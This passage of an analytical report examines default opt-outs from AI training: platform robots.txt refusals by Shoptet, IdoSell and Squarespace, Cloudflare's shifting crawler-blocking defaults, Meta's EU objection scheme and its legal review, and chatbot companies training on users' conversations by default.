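Most sites refuse AI crawlers where the platform does so by default, and hardly any do where the customer has to turn the refusal on. The gap is at least 58 percentage points, about twice the average effect of a default in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. However, customers were not randomly assigned to platforms, so differences in what they want may explain part of the gap. A Polish shopkeeper, for example, may have different preferences from a German consultant with a Squarespace page.

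The two shop platforms also refuse in different ways. IdoSell uses its file to tell AI crawlers to stay away, and a merchant who wants to admit them has to set a switch to "yes". Shoptet adds the line "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no", in a format that Cloudflare introduced in 2025. In this format, "yes" allows a use, "no" refuses it, and omitting a use expresses no preference. Because the line lists uses rather than crawlers, it doesn't need updating when a new crawler appears, but it only works with AI companies that recognise the format.

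A list of crawler names may also be legally weaker. Lawenda cites a 2024 case about a news monitoring service in which an Amsterdam court found that a robots.txt file refusing only certain AI crawlers was insufficient.

### Shoptet's new line

Shoptet's refusal was weeks old when Lawenda measured it. In archived copies of 25 shops, the line refusing AI crawlers appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Shopkeepers acting separately were unlikely to add identical lines within the same few weeks, so Lawenda concludes that Shoptet probably added the line to all its shops in a single release.

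Shoptet's help pages describe three settings, for search, AI answers and AI training, which shopkeepers can each allow, disallow or leave unset. The defaults allow search, disallow training and leave AI answers unset, which produces the exact line Lawenda found. A trial shop opened on 5 November had these values already selected.

About 1 percent of Shoptet's shops permit all three uses, and between 32 and 39 percent have no such line. Shoptet may not have applied the setting to every existing shop, since it seems unlikely that a third of shopkeepers had found and cleared a new setting within about two months. Lawenda's data don't show how many shops removed the line and how many never had it, so the 60 to 67 percent is a poor measure of how many customers stay with the default. IdoSell's figure is easier to interpret. At most about 5 percent of its shops had turned the refusal off.

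### One template and two national webs

Shoptet has so many Czech and Slovak shops that its template raises the share of listed sites refusing AI training in both countries. Without the template, the Czech share would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent and the Slovak share from 2.94 to 0.88 percent. Both would then be within the range for the other three countries, which is 0.58 to 1.68 percent when each country's largest source of refusals is also excluded. The calculation assumes that none of the Shoptet shops would have refused on their own, which is probably close to the truth, since few shopping sites elsewhere refuse.

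Czech law requires a machine-readable refusal for online works, while Slovak law sets no particular form, yet sites in the two countries refuse at similar rates and in much the same way. Platforms statistically account for 90 percent of the difference between Czechia and Germany and 84 percent of the difference between Slovakia and Germany. They explain much less in Poland, where more refusals come from individual files and from Cloudflare's managed file. Five countries are too few to show whether the wording of the law also matters.

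### Sites missing from the lists

Because Lawenda's lists come from Common Crawl, they leave out most sites that refuse its crawler, CCBot. Shoptet's refusal doesn't name CCBot, so its shops stay on the lists. The lists therefore miss many of the refusals that site owners set themselves but include most of those that shop platforms set.

Lawenda's random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains contained 7,787 working sites, of which 2,010 were on the Common Crawl list. Of the sites not on the list, 2.75 percent refused CCBot, compared with 0.35 percent of those on it. Refusals that didn't name CCBot were about equally common in both groups.

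Platform defaults produced 71 percent of the refusals on the Slovak list but only 30 percent of those in the random sample. Without the default refusals in the sample, the Slovak rate would drop from 4.3 to about 3.0 percent, whereas removing Shoptet's template alone would eliminate more than two-thirds of the refusals on the list. A single company still has a large influence on the Slovak figures, but less than the list suggests. The Czech register doesn't publish its domains, so nobody knows how far the Czech figures would move.

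The bias also makes Cloudflare's managed file look rarer than it is, because the file refuses CCBot. Of the 47 sites in the Slovak sample that used the file, only one was on the list. That is 0.05 percent of the 2,010 listed sites, compared with 0.6 percent of the whole sample. The 2.09 percent in the table is therefore not an upper limit for Cloudflare's customers in general.

### Association and cause

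Lawenda also used statistical models to compare sites on different platforms in the same country. The models use odds, the share of sites that refuse divided by the share that don't. Compared with sites on no recognised platform, the odds of refusing were 1,189 times as high for IdoSell shops and 181 times as high for Shoptet shops, but less than three times as high for Squarespace sites.

These ratios don't measure how much a default changes behaviour. Lawenda recognised the platforms from robots.txt, the same file that contains the refusal. If a shopkeeper replaced Shoptet's file, the shop counted as having no platform. Some customers who departed from the default were therefore left out of their platform's group, which makes the default look stronger. Customers also choose their platform, and those who choose IdoSell may differ from other site owners in ways the models don't include.

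The archived Shoptet files are better evidence of a cause, though there are only 25, because they show the same shops before and after the change. The platform's own release is the only likely explanation for the same line appearing in nearly all of them. The files show that Shoptet's decision produced the refusals, but not how many shopkeepers noticed or what they would have chosen if asked.

### Artists and other Squarespace customers

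Squarespace's 0.19 percent is far below the 17 percent of artists who, according to Liu and colleagues, had turned on the same switch, but the two figures describe different groups. Lawenda counted every live Squarespace site on the lists for five European countries, whatever its purpose. Liu and colleagues counted only artists, who have more reason than most people to object to AI training. If one in a hundred Squarespace customers were an artist, and 17 percent of those artists but nobody else used the switch, the overall rate would be 0.17 percent.

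Even within Lawenda's data, the refusal rate depends on which sites are counted. Of all sites with a Squarespace file, 1.8 percent refused AI crawlers, but the full set includes sites that their owners hadn't published. If Squarespace's switch names CCBot, the lists may also miss some live sites that refuse, as they do for Cloudflare.

The 17 percent figure is a better guide to what a simple switch achieves among people with a strong reason to use it, while the 0.19 percent figure is closer to what happens when a platform offers it to everyone.

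### Cloudflare's one-click block

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages quickly and filtering out attacks. More than 20 percent of the web uses it. Every request to one of these sites passes through Cloudflare, so it can block an AI crawler whether or not the crawler obeys robots.txt. It uses declared names and internet addresses to recognise crawlers that identify themselves, and looks for technical patterns in traffic to catch those that pose as ordinary browsers.

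In July 2024 Cloudflare gave all customers a free button to block AI crawlers. A year later, Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than a million customers had used it. Calculating the rate of uptake would also require the number of customers who could have used it.

Cloudflare found that only about 37 percent of the 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file, and 7.8 percent of those files refused GPTBot. In July 2025 it therefore began offering a managed robots.txt, which it keeps up to date and which asks AI companies not to train on the site. It also added an option to block AI crawlers only on parts of a site that carry advertising.

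By late September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used the managed file, according to a press release from Cloudflare (2025). Cloudflare had encouraged new customers to turn it on when they added a site. Many site owners may therefore have accepted a prompt without ever looking for the setting.

### Asked or blocked?

Cloudflare also changed how it treats new domains in July 2025, but accounts of the change differ. In a post on 1 July, Cloudflare announced that it was "changing the default to block AI crawlers". Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote a year later in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Cloudflare blocked training crawlers on new domains "by default unless domain owners chose otherwise". But Cloudflare's technical post from the same day as the announcement describes options that owners would see when adding a site. Lawenda, citing the press release, likewise describes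 a question about whether to block AI crawlers.

These accounts are consistent if owners saw the question and blocking applied unless they chose something else, which is the most likely reading. The July 2025 rule would then be a default refusal that owners could see when they signed up, rather than a true prompted choice, because someone who clicked past the page would still have blocking turned on. The rule applied only to new domains, so owners of existing sites still had to find the button themselves.

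### The plan for September 2026

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced another change, planned for 15 September. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* divided AI crawlers into search crawlers, training crawlers and agents (programs that visit a page on someone's behalf). OpenAI makes a similar division with its three crawler names.

For new domains, Cloudflare would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising but still allow search crawlers. Lee and Becker argue that an advertisement shows the owner wants people to see the page. eWeek's *Deadline Set* reported that the change would also apply to existing free-plan customers who had never adjusted their settings.

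The most controversial part of Cloudflare's plan concerned crawlers with several purposes. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one main crawler for both search and training. Cloudflare planned to apply the strictest relevant setting, so blocking training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot. The plan also covered customers who had pressed the old one-click button. Someone who had pressed it in 2024 to keep a blog out of AI training would have begun blocking Google's search crawler in September 2026 without doing anything further. Owners could prevent this in their security settings, and Cloudflare promised to remind them before the deadline.

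Site owners had reason to worry about the change. In early August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed an anecdotal claim that blocking AI training through Cloudflare already kept Googlebot out. Cloudflare later stated that its blocks had not applied to crawlers like Googlebot before September, and one anecdote is weak evidence otherwise.

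The Next Web (2026) doubted that one company could change how the AI industry collects data. It noted that Google and Apple already offered separate opt-outs that might get around Cloudflare's block. Britain was also requiring Google to let publishers refuse AI search without losing their place in ordinary results.

### What took effect

Cloudflare softened the plan before the deadline. On 21 August, Lee announced Bot Preference Sync in *Say it once*. The feature turns a customer's settings into robots.txt rules and adds new crawlers to them over time. Cloudflare also changed its defaults, as the same post explains. It now refuses training by default for new customers who tick a statement that their site earns money from pages with ads, while other new customers start with no refusals.

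| Date | What happens to a new domain if the owner leaves the settings alone |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloudflare offers a one-click block but doesn't turn it on |
| July 2025 | Cloudflare blocks training crawlers |
| Plan of July 2026 | Cloudflare blocks training crawlers and agents on pages with ads and allows crawlers used only for search |
| Since August–September 2026 | If the owner has said the site earns money from ads, Cloudflare refuses training but allows search; otherwise it refuses nothing |

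A bakery that adds its website today therefore gets the opposite default from one that did so in autumn 2025, unless its pages carry ads.

Cloudflare customers have had four settings for AI training since 15 September, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). They can allow it, disallow it, block crawlers on pages with ads, or block them everywhere. "Disallow" blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It lets approved multi-purpose crawlers in for search and asks them, through robots.txt, not to train on the pages. "Block" now shuts out Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot altogether. Blocks that customers had set earlier became the milder robots.txt rule, so they did not remove anyone from Google.

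Cloudflare's documentation made the distinction harder to understand. In late September its help page still described the July plan, with three settings and a block on every multi-purpose crawler, so a site owner who read it before choosing would have learned the wrong rule.

Lee sets four conditions for a multi-purpose crawler to keep its access. Its operator must obey robots.txt rules that refuse training and let site owners opt out of AI summaries. It must also tell owners which of their pages were available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results. On sites that disallow training, Cloudflare still blocks multi-purpose crawlers that don't meet these conditions.

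### How Google and the others responded

Google, Apple and Microsoft did not split their crawlers. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes the September rules as a model shared with the three companies. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple already honoured refusals of training, but that Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. Microsoft aims to add support in early 2027. Until then, Bingbot can fetch pages from a site that disallows training, even though Microsoft doesn't yet read the refusal.

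This reversed the incentives of the July plan. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* described that plan as rewarding companies such as OpenAI, which use separate crawlers for search and training, and punishing Google, Apple and Microsoft, which don't. The setting Cloudflare finally adopted blocks OpenAI's training crawler but lets Googlebot collect the page, with Google promising not to train on it. The companies that made their crawlers easiest to refuse are now treated more strictly. The same article argues that blocking also hurts smaller and newer AI developers most, because they can't afford many licences and lack the data that older companies have already collected.

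Cloudflare got something in return, since site owners can now refuse training without losing search traffic from Google. Requiring Google to show which pages were available for training would also be an improvement if the information is complete.

At the end of October, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared robots.txt signal that gives sites another way to opt out of AI training. The companies are handling it differently, according to Southern (2026) in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Google will also apply it to grounding, in which its Gemini chatbot uses web pages to support its answers. A site owner who wants to refuse training but still appear in those answers may therefore not want to use the signal.

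Some site owners already refuse Microsoft's AI training with page labels called NoArchive and NoCache. Microsoft is switching to a new signal, and these owners will lose that refusal on 1 March 2027 unless they adopt the new signal, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Those who miss the news will be treated as permitting training by default, even if they objected years ago.

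### How many Cloudflare customers refuse

Rijo reports that in September 2026, 17 percent of the sites on Cloudflare's network blocked AI training and fewer than 1 percent blocked search. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* similarly found that customers who use the company's tool for controlling AI crawlers mostly block other AI crawlers and leave Googlebot alone.

The 17 percent is at least eight times the share of sites Lawenda found using the managed robots.txt. Much of the difference arises because the two figures measure different things. A block in Cloudflare's network doesn't appear in robots.txt, so Lawenda couldn't see it, and the Common Crawl lists leave out most sites with the managed file. Lawenda also studied only five countries.

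The 17 percent is also an imprecise measure of how many owners chose to refuse. It probably combines owners who pressed the button or answered the question at sign-up with owners who joined after July 2025 and left Cloudflare's choice in place. We can't tell how many customers kept the 2025 default, because Cloudflare's announcements of July 2025, July 2026 and August 2026 give no count of those who changed a setting it had chosen for them. Even so, 17 percent is far below the shares at IdoSell and Shoptet, so the contrast between the two kinds of default remains after the correction.

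### Whose choice it is

When a Shoptet shop refuses AI crawlers, this is a clear case of delegated consent. The decision is at least partly Shoptet's, and it also becomes the shopkeeper's if they see the setting and keep it.

Platforms and networks make different guesses about what their customers want. Lee suggests that an online furniture shop may want AI companies to train on everything, so that its products come up when someone asks a chatbot for "the best sofa for a small apartment". So Cloudflare refuses no AI crawlers by default for a shop without ads. Shoptet and IdoSell, whose customers are all shops, refuse them by default. Unless shops in Central Europe want something quite different from shops elsewhere, one of these defaults must be wrong for many shops.

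Only about 4 percent of popular shopping sites refuse GPTBot, but this may be because most shops keep the default they have, not because they welcome training. Nearly all of IdoSell's shops refuse, which is equally weak evidence of what their owners want.

A platform's own interests may also influence its guess. Cloudflare has built a marketplace in which AI companies pay for access to websites. Weiss and colleagues write that control over access created scarcity, which gave publishers leverage and led to better deals. Cloudflare therefore stands to gain when many sites refuse, but it would suffer if its customers disappeared from Google. A default that refuses training and allows search on sites with ads is compatible with both interests, so Cloudflare may not have chosen it purely for publishers' sake, even though it suits them.

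Managing a site's robots.txt for its owner can also make the owner's choice less precise. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that Cloudflare writes the file by default from three settings that can't express a separate policy for each crawler. A newspaper with a licensing deal might want to admit OpenAI's training crawler and refuse everyone else's. Lee acknowledges this and advises such customers to turn the feature off and write their own file. A large publisher can easily do that, but a small one would have to do the work that the feature was supposed to remove.

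Lawenda considers it an open question whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's refusal under European copyright law. Platform and hosting defaults produced between 15 and 78 percent of refusals on the five lists. Advertisers objected to Do Not Track on the grounds that a default setting isn't the user's own choice, and a court that accepted that argument here could invalidate a large share of these refusals at once.

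The Hamburg appeal court attributed a photo agency's refusal to the photographer because a contract connected them. A shopkeeper also has a contract with Shoptet, and its terms could authorise the platform to refuse. That argument is weaker for pictures owned by a manufacturer, which may never have heard of Shoptet.

Whether AI crawlers are refused or permitted by default, one company, rather than its customers, sets the outcome for thousands of sites. Lawenda points out that a few such decisions can affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training.

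### A disclosed default, a question or no default

Of Lawenda's three designs, a default refusal that the platform discloses to its customers protects the most sites. Asking owners at sign-up gives the best evidence that they made the choice. Lawenda thinks leaving the setting to owners gives them the most autonomy, but few of them use it.

A disclosed default helps owners who object to training and would never have found the setting, but it works badly for those who would welcome training and don't know that their platform has refused it. Only customers who open the settings page see the values already selected there, so an email to every customer would be a better disclosure. A narrow refusal also does less damage when the platform misjudges what an owner wants. Shoptet's line leaves search open and doesn't address AI answers, so a shop can still appear in both, while a broader block could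 make it harder for AI assistants to find the shop.

**A question at sign-up** takes little effort, since an owner answers it once per domain rather than on every visit, as with a cookie banner. But experiments with banners show how easily a pre-selected answer or a brighter button can decide the result. If blocking was the default answer to Cloudflare's 2025 question, the responses can't show how many owners wanted to block. A sign-up question also misses everyone who joined earlier, unless the platform asks them separately. Cloudflare planned to require users of its older managed file to review and confirm their preferences when moving to the new one.

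Cloudflare asks owners whether their site carries ads and uses the answer to choose a default for AI training. Most people can answer that more easily than they can decide what they think about AI training. But how a site earns money is only a rough guide to whether its owner objects. An illustrator's portfolio usually has no ads, so it starts out open to training, although the survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that many artists would want to refuse.

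Squarespace sets no default, which leaves every option open to the site owner. This suits owners who follow AI crawling closely but mostly fails the rest, because an owner who doesn't know about a setting has little use for the choice it offers.

If a platform can reach its customers, it seems best to ask them a neutral question about AI training, with no answer preselected. For customers who never reply, refusing only AI training is easier to defend than permitting it, because a mistaken refusal is easier to correct. If the platform published the answers and the number of customers who never replied, they would be more direct evidence of what ordinary site owners want than millions of robots.txt files.

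## Meta's use of European posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both stores its users' posts and trains AI models on them. It also writes the form that users fill in to refuse. Since 27 May 2025, it has run an opt-out scheme for the public posts of adults in the European Union.

### The plan of 2024

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its language model on what adults had shared publicly. The Irish regulator leads the supervision of many large technology companies under EU data protection law because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

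From 22 May, Meta sent users 2 billion notifications and emails with a link to an online objection form, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Its new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June, five weeks after the first notices. To refuse, a user had to open the form, fill it in and send it before training began.

Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) describes the objection form as three clicks away, with fewer fields than those of other AI companies in the EU and wording that people with a lower reading age could follow. According to CoinGeek, Max Schrems, co-founder of the Vienna privacy group noyb, thought Meta had made objecting "absurdly difficult". The two descriptions are less contradictory than they sound, because Meta was comparing its form with its rivals' forms, while Schrems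 was comparing it with the single click it usually takes to consent.

noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries. The Irish regulator had concerns of its own and asked Meta to wait, and in June 2024 Meta paused the plan. In September the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together, for a formal opinion, which the board issued in December. Meta said that the board had "affirmed" that its original approach was legal, according to Fortune (2025). The Irish regulator, which had asked for the opinion, describes it only as general criteria for assessing such cases.

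### The second attempt

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, and sent new notices in its apps and by email. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes since the first plan. The form was easier to use. It worked inside the apps and in every European country, which suggests the earlier form had not always done so. People had more notice, and the notices explained how to switch all their published posts from public to private. Meta also added filters and steps to remove identifying details from the data.

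*Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, explains that users could object through a form without giving reasons, and that Meta confirmed the objection in a pop-up or an email. An official Icelandic notice on Island.is adds that some people had to log in to see the form.

Objections from 2024 still counted only if Meta had confirmed them at the time. Anyone without a confirmation had to object again, but some people who had filled in the first form may have assumed that was enough.

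The objection covered less than many users probably expected:

| Material | What an objection does |
|---|---|
| Public posts, comments, photos and videos on the user's own account, including old ones | Keeps them out of future training |
| The same material on the user's other accounts | Covers accounts linked in Meta's Accounts Centre; others need their own objection |
| Photos of the user, or posts about them, on someone else's account | Nothing, unless the other person objects too |
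| Conversations with the Meta AI chatbot | Nothing, because Meta offers no way to refuse |
| Personal data that Meta gets from the open web or under licence | Needs a separate form |

If a man objects but his sister has posted ten years of family photographs on a public account, Meta can still train on the pictures of him. He can ask her to object or to delete them, but she decides what happens with her account. People who have never had an account can use the separate form for data from elsewhere, but it asks for more detail than the form for account holders and requires supporting documents.

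Avoiding the chatbot isn't entirely up to each user either. heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* notes that people can also activate it in group chats, and that Meta then trains on those parts of the conversation. Meta says it does not train on other private messages. The article adds that OpenAI, Google and others may collect public posts too, and an objection sent to Meta doesn't bind them. Making posts private offers wider protection, but users then lose their public audience.

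Meta said people could object "at any time", but a late objection only affects later training. The Maltese regulator therefore told users to object before the end of May if they wanted to keep their past posts out of the training data (IDPC, *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, 2025).

### Legitimate interest instead of consent

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, which can include public posts. One basis is consent, which would have required an opt-in scheme.

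Meta relies on another basis, legitimate interest. This lets a company use personal data without asking if it has a lawful purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Those people have a right to object. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that Meta has an economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product.

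Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a limited right to object to the use of their data. They must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and a company can continue if it shows compelling reasons. Meta promised to honour every objection, which is more than the law requires.

Much of the dispute is about whether Meta needs the data. Meta argues that models trained without European posts would serve Europeans badly. The copyright policy brief it funded makes the same argument about language and culture. Meta also says that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European data, but that doesn't show that the practice is lawful.

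Schrems replies that Meta doesn't need everybody's posts. In The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*, he says Meta has about 400 million European users and that if 10 percent of them agreed, that would be enough for its AI to learn the EU's languages. He may be right about German or French, where a tenth of the posts is still an enormous amount of text, but this is less obvious for Maltese or Estonian. It's hard to say who is right without an experiment that measures how much worse a model gets with a tenth of the data.

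noyb also relies on an earlier ruling. The EU's Court of Justice had refused to accept legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's targeted advertising, and Schrems asks in The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) how it could then justify taking all the data for AI training. The comparison helps noyb, but it doesn't decide the question. Targeted advertising uses a person's data to influence that same person, whereas training mostly uses it to learn general patterns, so a court could weigh the two differently.

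### The ruling in Cologne

The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop the training. It sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April 2025 and applied for an injunction on 12 May, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. The Cologne Higher Regional Court rejected the application on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that training needs large amounts of data, and that, given Meta's safeguards, the company's interest outweighed that of its users. It saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest platforms. The court also considered that Meta had announced the plan in 2024 and told users about their right to object. The notice and the form were therefore part of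 the court's reason for finding the scheme lawful.

Freshfields (2025), another law firm, calls the decision convincing. According to a more cautious assessment on Mondaq, the ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. The court let Meta's interest prevail even though the posts may include sensitive information, such as details about health or religion, and data about children. An adult's public post can easily contain both, for example a picture of a child in hospital.

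noyb had sent its own cease-and-desist letter on 14 May 2025 and threatened an EU-wide injunction and a class action. noyb still listed the injunction as "Planned" in November 2026. The Cologne decision therefore remains the main court ruling on the scheme, and no court seems to have examined it in full proceedings.

### What the regulators decided

Ireland's Data Protection Commission states in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data, although news reports in May 2025 said it had confirmed that Meta's plan was legal. The regulator made recommendations, Meta followed a number of them, and the regulator let the training begin while keeping the option of stepping in later.

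The Hamburg authority similarly considered the training legally possible under certain conditions. It had also joined the Belgian and Dutch authorities in warning users about the plan (Euronews, 2025). The Maltese regulator was more doubtful and questioned whether people who had shared old posts with friends could reasonably have expected this use of them. This matters because users' reasonable expectations are a factor in weighing a company's interest under the GDPR.

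The Irish regulator also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards work. In May 2025, the regulator expected this report in October, but according to the annual report, Meta now has to deliver it after completing a training run with European data. Meta had therefore probably not completed one by the end of 2025. No version of the safeguards report appears to be public.

The regulator has been stricter about dates in other cases. LinkedIn, which began training on its European members' data in November 2025, has to report within five months. It also agreed to use less data, from a shorter period. The regulator's list of Meta's changes includes filtering but no such limit on the age of posts. When Meta began using facial recognition in March 2025 to find scam advertisements that use pictures of celebrities, it delivered the required report that August. Meta also made that system opt-in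 for celebrities.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, is firmer on private messages. Several unnamed companies had planned to train on messages that AI agents could reach through a user's account. The regulator told them that this would break the GDPR, and they dropped the plan. People are protected from that use without having to find a form, including those who only wrote to someone with an agent. For other training, the regulator reminded people of their right to opt out and encouraged them to read each company's policy.

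### A possible change in EU law

The EU may soon settle part of the argument about legitimate interest, because the European Commission has proposed a new GDPR article stating that AI development may rely on it. EAIF (2026), an industry group, welcomes the proposal and stresses that companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, and that people would keep the right to object.

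The member states' governments agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that it covers both developing and operating AI and requires no consent. He notes that companies often rely on legitimate interest already, so the article would mainly remove legal doubt. noyb's *AI* (2026) condemns the article as "digital expropriation". It isn't law yet, and negotiations can start only after the European Parliament settles its position, which it doesn't expect to do until February 2027.

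If the article passes, noyb will find it much harder to argue that Meta should have asked for consent. The quality of the notice and the form would then matter even more, because objecting would be users' main remaining control.

### What German users knew and wanted

noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany and published the results in August 2025. Only 7 percent wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (10 percent of men and 4 percent of women). Twenty-seven percent had not heard of the plan. About 40 percent of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39 percent of Facebook users remembered the email.

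These results come from a party to the dispute, and noyb (2025) does not give the wording of the questions. The wording matters most for the 7 percent figure. Someone who doesn't want Meta to use their posts may be strongly against it or may not care, and fewer people would say they want it than would say they don't mind it. The figure is good evidence that few people were enthusiastic, but it isn't evidence that 93 percent would have refused.

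The same caution applies to the 10 percent that Schrems considers enough. Seven percent is less than that, but a consent screen would probably get more than 7 percent to agree, since people accept many cookies they don't want.

noyb concludes from the survey that fewer than half of users saw Meta's warnings. The survey measured what people remembered months later, and many people forget an email they have opened. Meta did send notices to all users, according to the Irish regulator. But a notice that most people can't recall has done little to inform them, whatever the reason. Only 21 percent of those aged 16 to 30 remembered being told by Meta, compared with 48 percent of those over 60.

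Far more people had heard of the plan than remembered a notice, so many must have learned about it from the news or friends. A smaller company that changed its terms would get much less coverage, and its users might depend entirely on the notice. Having heard of the plan also doesn't mean that someone knew how to object to it.

noyb then extends the result to the whole EU and estimates that 68.5 million people never heard of the plan. Twenty-seven percent of the 274 million users it assumes would actually be 74 million. Either number also assumes that other Europeans were as well informed as Germans, who had a consumer lawsuit in their own news.

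There seems to be no independent survey about Meta's plan. The closest is the Irish regulator's public attitudes survey of May 2025. GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern* describes it as a sign of growing concern about the use of personal data, but it was the regulator's first such survey, so it can't show that concern has grown. It offers some support for the view that people are uneasy, but none for the 7 percent figure, because it didn't cover Meta's plan.

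### The missing number of objections

Meta has never published how many people objected. The Irish regulator gives no figure in its May 2025 statement or its annual report. Meta almost certainly knows the number, because it has to remove those accounts from the training data.

Nobody outside Meta can calculate uptake without knowing how many users objected. Using noyb's figure of 274 million users, 2.7 million objections would mean an uptake of about 1 percent, and 27 million would mean about 10 percent. The higher rate would be remarkable for a form that most people had to find through a notice they don't remember. Even at 10 percent, if the German survey is roughly right for the EU, more than eight in ten users would be included without having wanted to be. Some of them wouldn't mind, but a very large number could have minded and never objected.

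Separate figures for 2024 and 2025 would be even more useful, since Meta offered two versions of the form to largely the same people. A jump in objections after the easier form appeared would suggest that the first one had put people off. The test wouldn't be clean, because the second plan had its own publicity and the most determined users had already objected. Figures by country could make the comparison clearer, particularly for any countries where the first form hadn't worked. The Irish regulator could ask for these figures in the report Meta still owes.

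## Chatbots and coding assistants that train on conversations

Most of the large American chatbot companies train on their users' conversations unless the user turns this off in the settings. People often tell a chatbot things they would never post in public, such as the details of an illness, so these defaults can expose more than Meta's default for Facebook posts.

### Consumers are in, businesses are out

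King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 privacy policies, help pages and similar documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic announced that August. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may use conversations to improve its AI models. They found a way to opt out at four of the companies, but no clear one in the documents from Amazon or Meta.

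Even specialists found the rules hard to piece together. They needed six documents for OpenAI alone, and nearly every company described some of its practices only on a secondary page. Someone who read all of a company's main privacy policy could still miss what the company does with chats.

The same companies generally don't train on business customers' chats. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't train on content from its business, university and health care workspaces unless the organisation chooses to share it. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system in which consumers, unlike paying customers, have to opt out. But the consumer rule also covers some paid subscriptions, including Claude Max and GitHub Copilot Pro+. A freelance programmer who pays for Copilot Pro+ has to opt out, while an employee whose firm pays for Copilot Business doesn't.

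Businesses probably get the better default because they have confidential documents, lawyers who read the terms, and enough money at stake to switch providers. Developers seem to expect these customers to object to an opt-out scheme. The split also shows that a company can run an opt-in scheme for part of its service, though it may still need consumers' chats for training.

Rules for teenagers vary more. In 2025 Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in, Microsoft didn't train on chats from users under 18, and Anthropic didn't accept users under 18. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate rule for teenagers, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

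### The settings in ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT users can turn training off under "Data controls" in the settings. King and colleagues object to the switch's label, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing look selfish. OpenAI explains below the label that it trains on the user's content, so the wording nudges users to allow training more than it hides what the switch does. People can also start a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on unless they save it and their settings allow training.

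Which products an opt-out covers can depend on where the user makes it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, the opt-out switch in ChatGPT didn't cover Sora, the company's video generator, which had its own. A request through OpenAI's separate privacy portal covered both. Someone who used only the obvious switch in ChatGPT could easily think they had opted out of both.

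Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that turning off the "Keep activity" setting in the Gemini chatbot keeps future chats out of training, with some exceptions such as feedback. According to another Google help page, turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Docs, Google Maps, Spotify and most other apps. A user who wants Gemini to search their email therefore has to leave on the setting that permits training. This is a stronger deterrent than a few extra clicks, because users lose these connections for as long as the setting is off.

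Google trains on users' typed chats unless they opt out, but it trains on their audio, and on video from its live conversation feature, only if they turn on a separate setting. One app therefore contains both an opt-out scheme and an opt-in scheme. Under European law, Google relies on consent for these recordings and on legitimate interest for other chat data, the same basis that Meta uses for posts.

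Google sometimes tells users about human review without being asked. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes an on-screen warning that people review some saved chats and that users can stop this for future chats by changing the setting. A warning like this probably reaches many people who would never open a privacy policy.

### Anthropic's pop-up

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on conversations with its Claude chatbot only if the user had explicitly agreed. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, on those plans. Business, government and education accounts kept their old terms.

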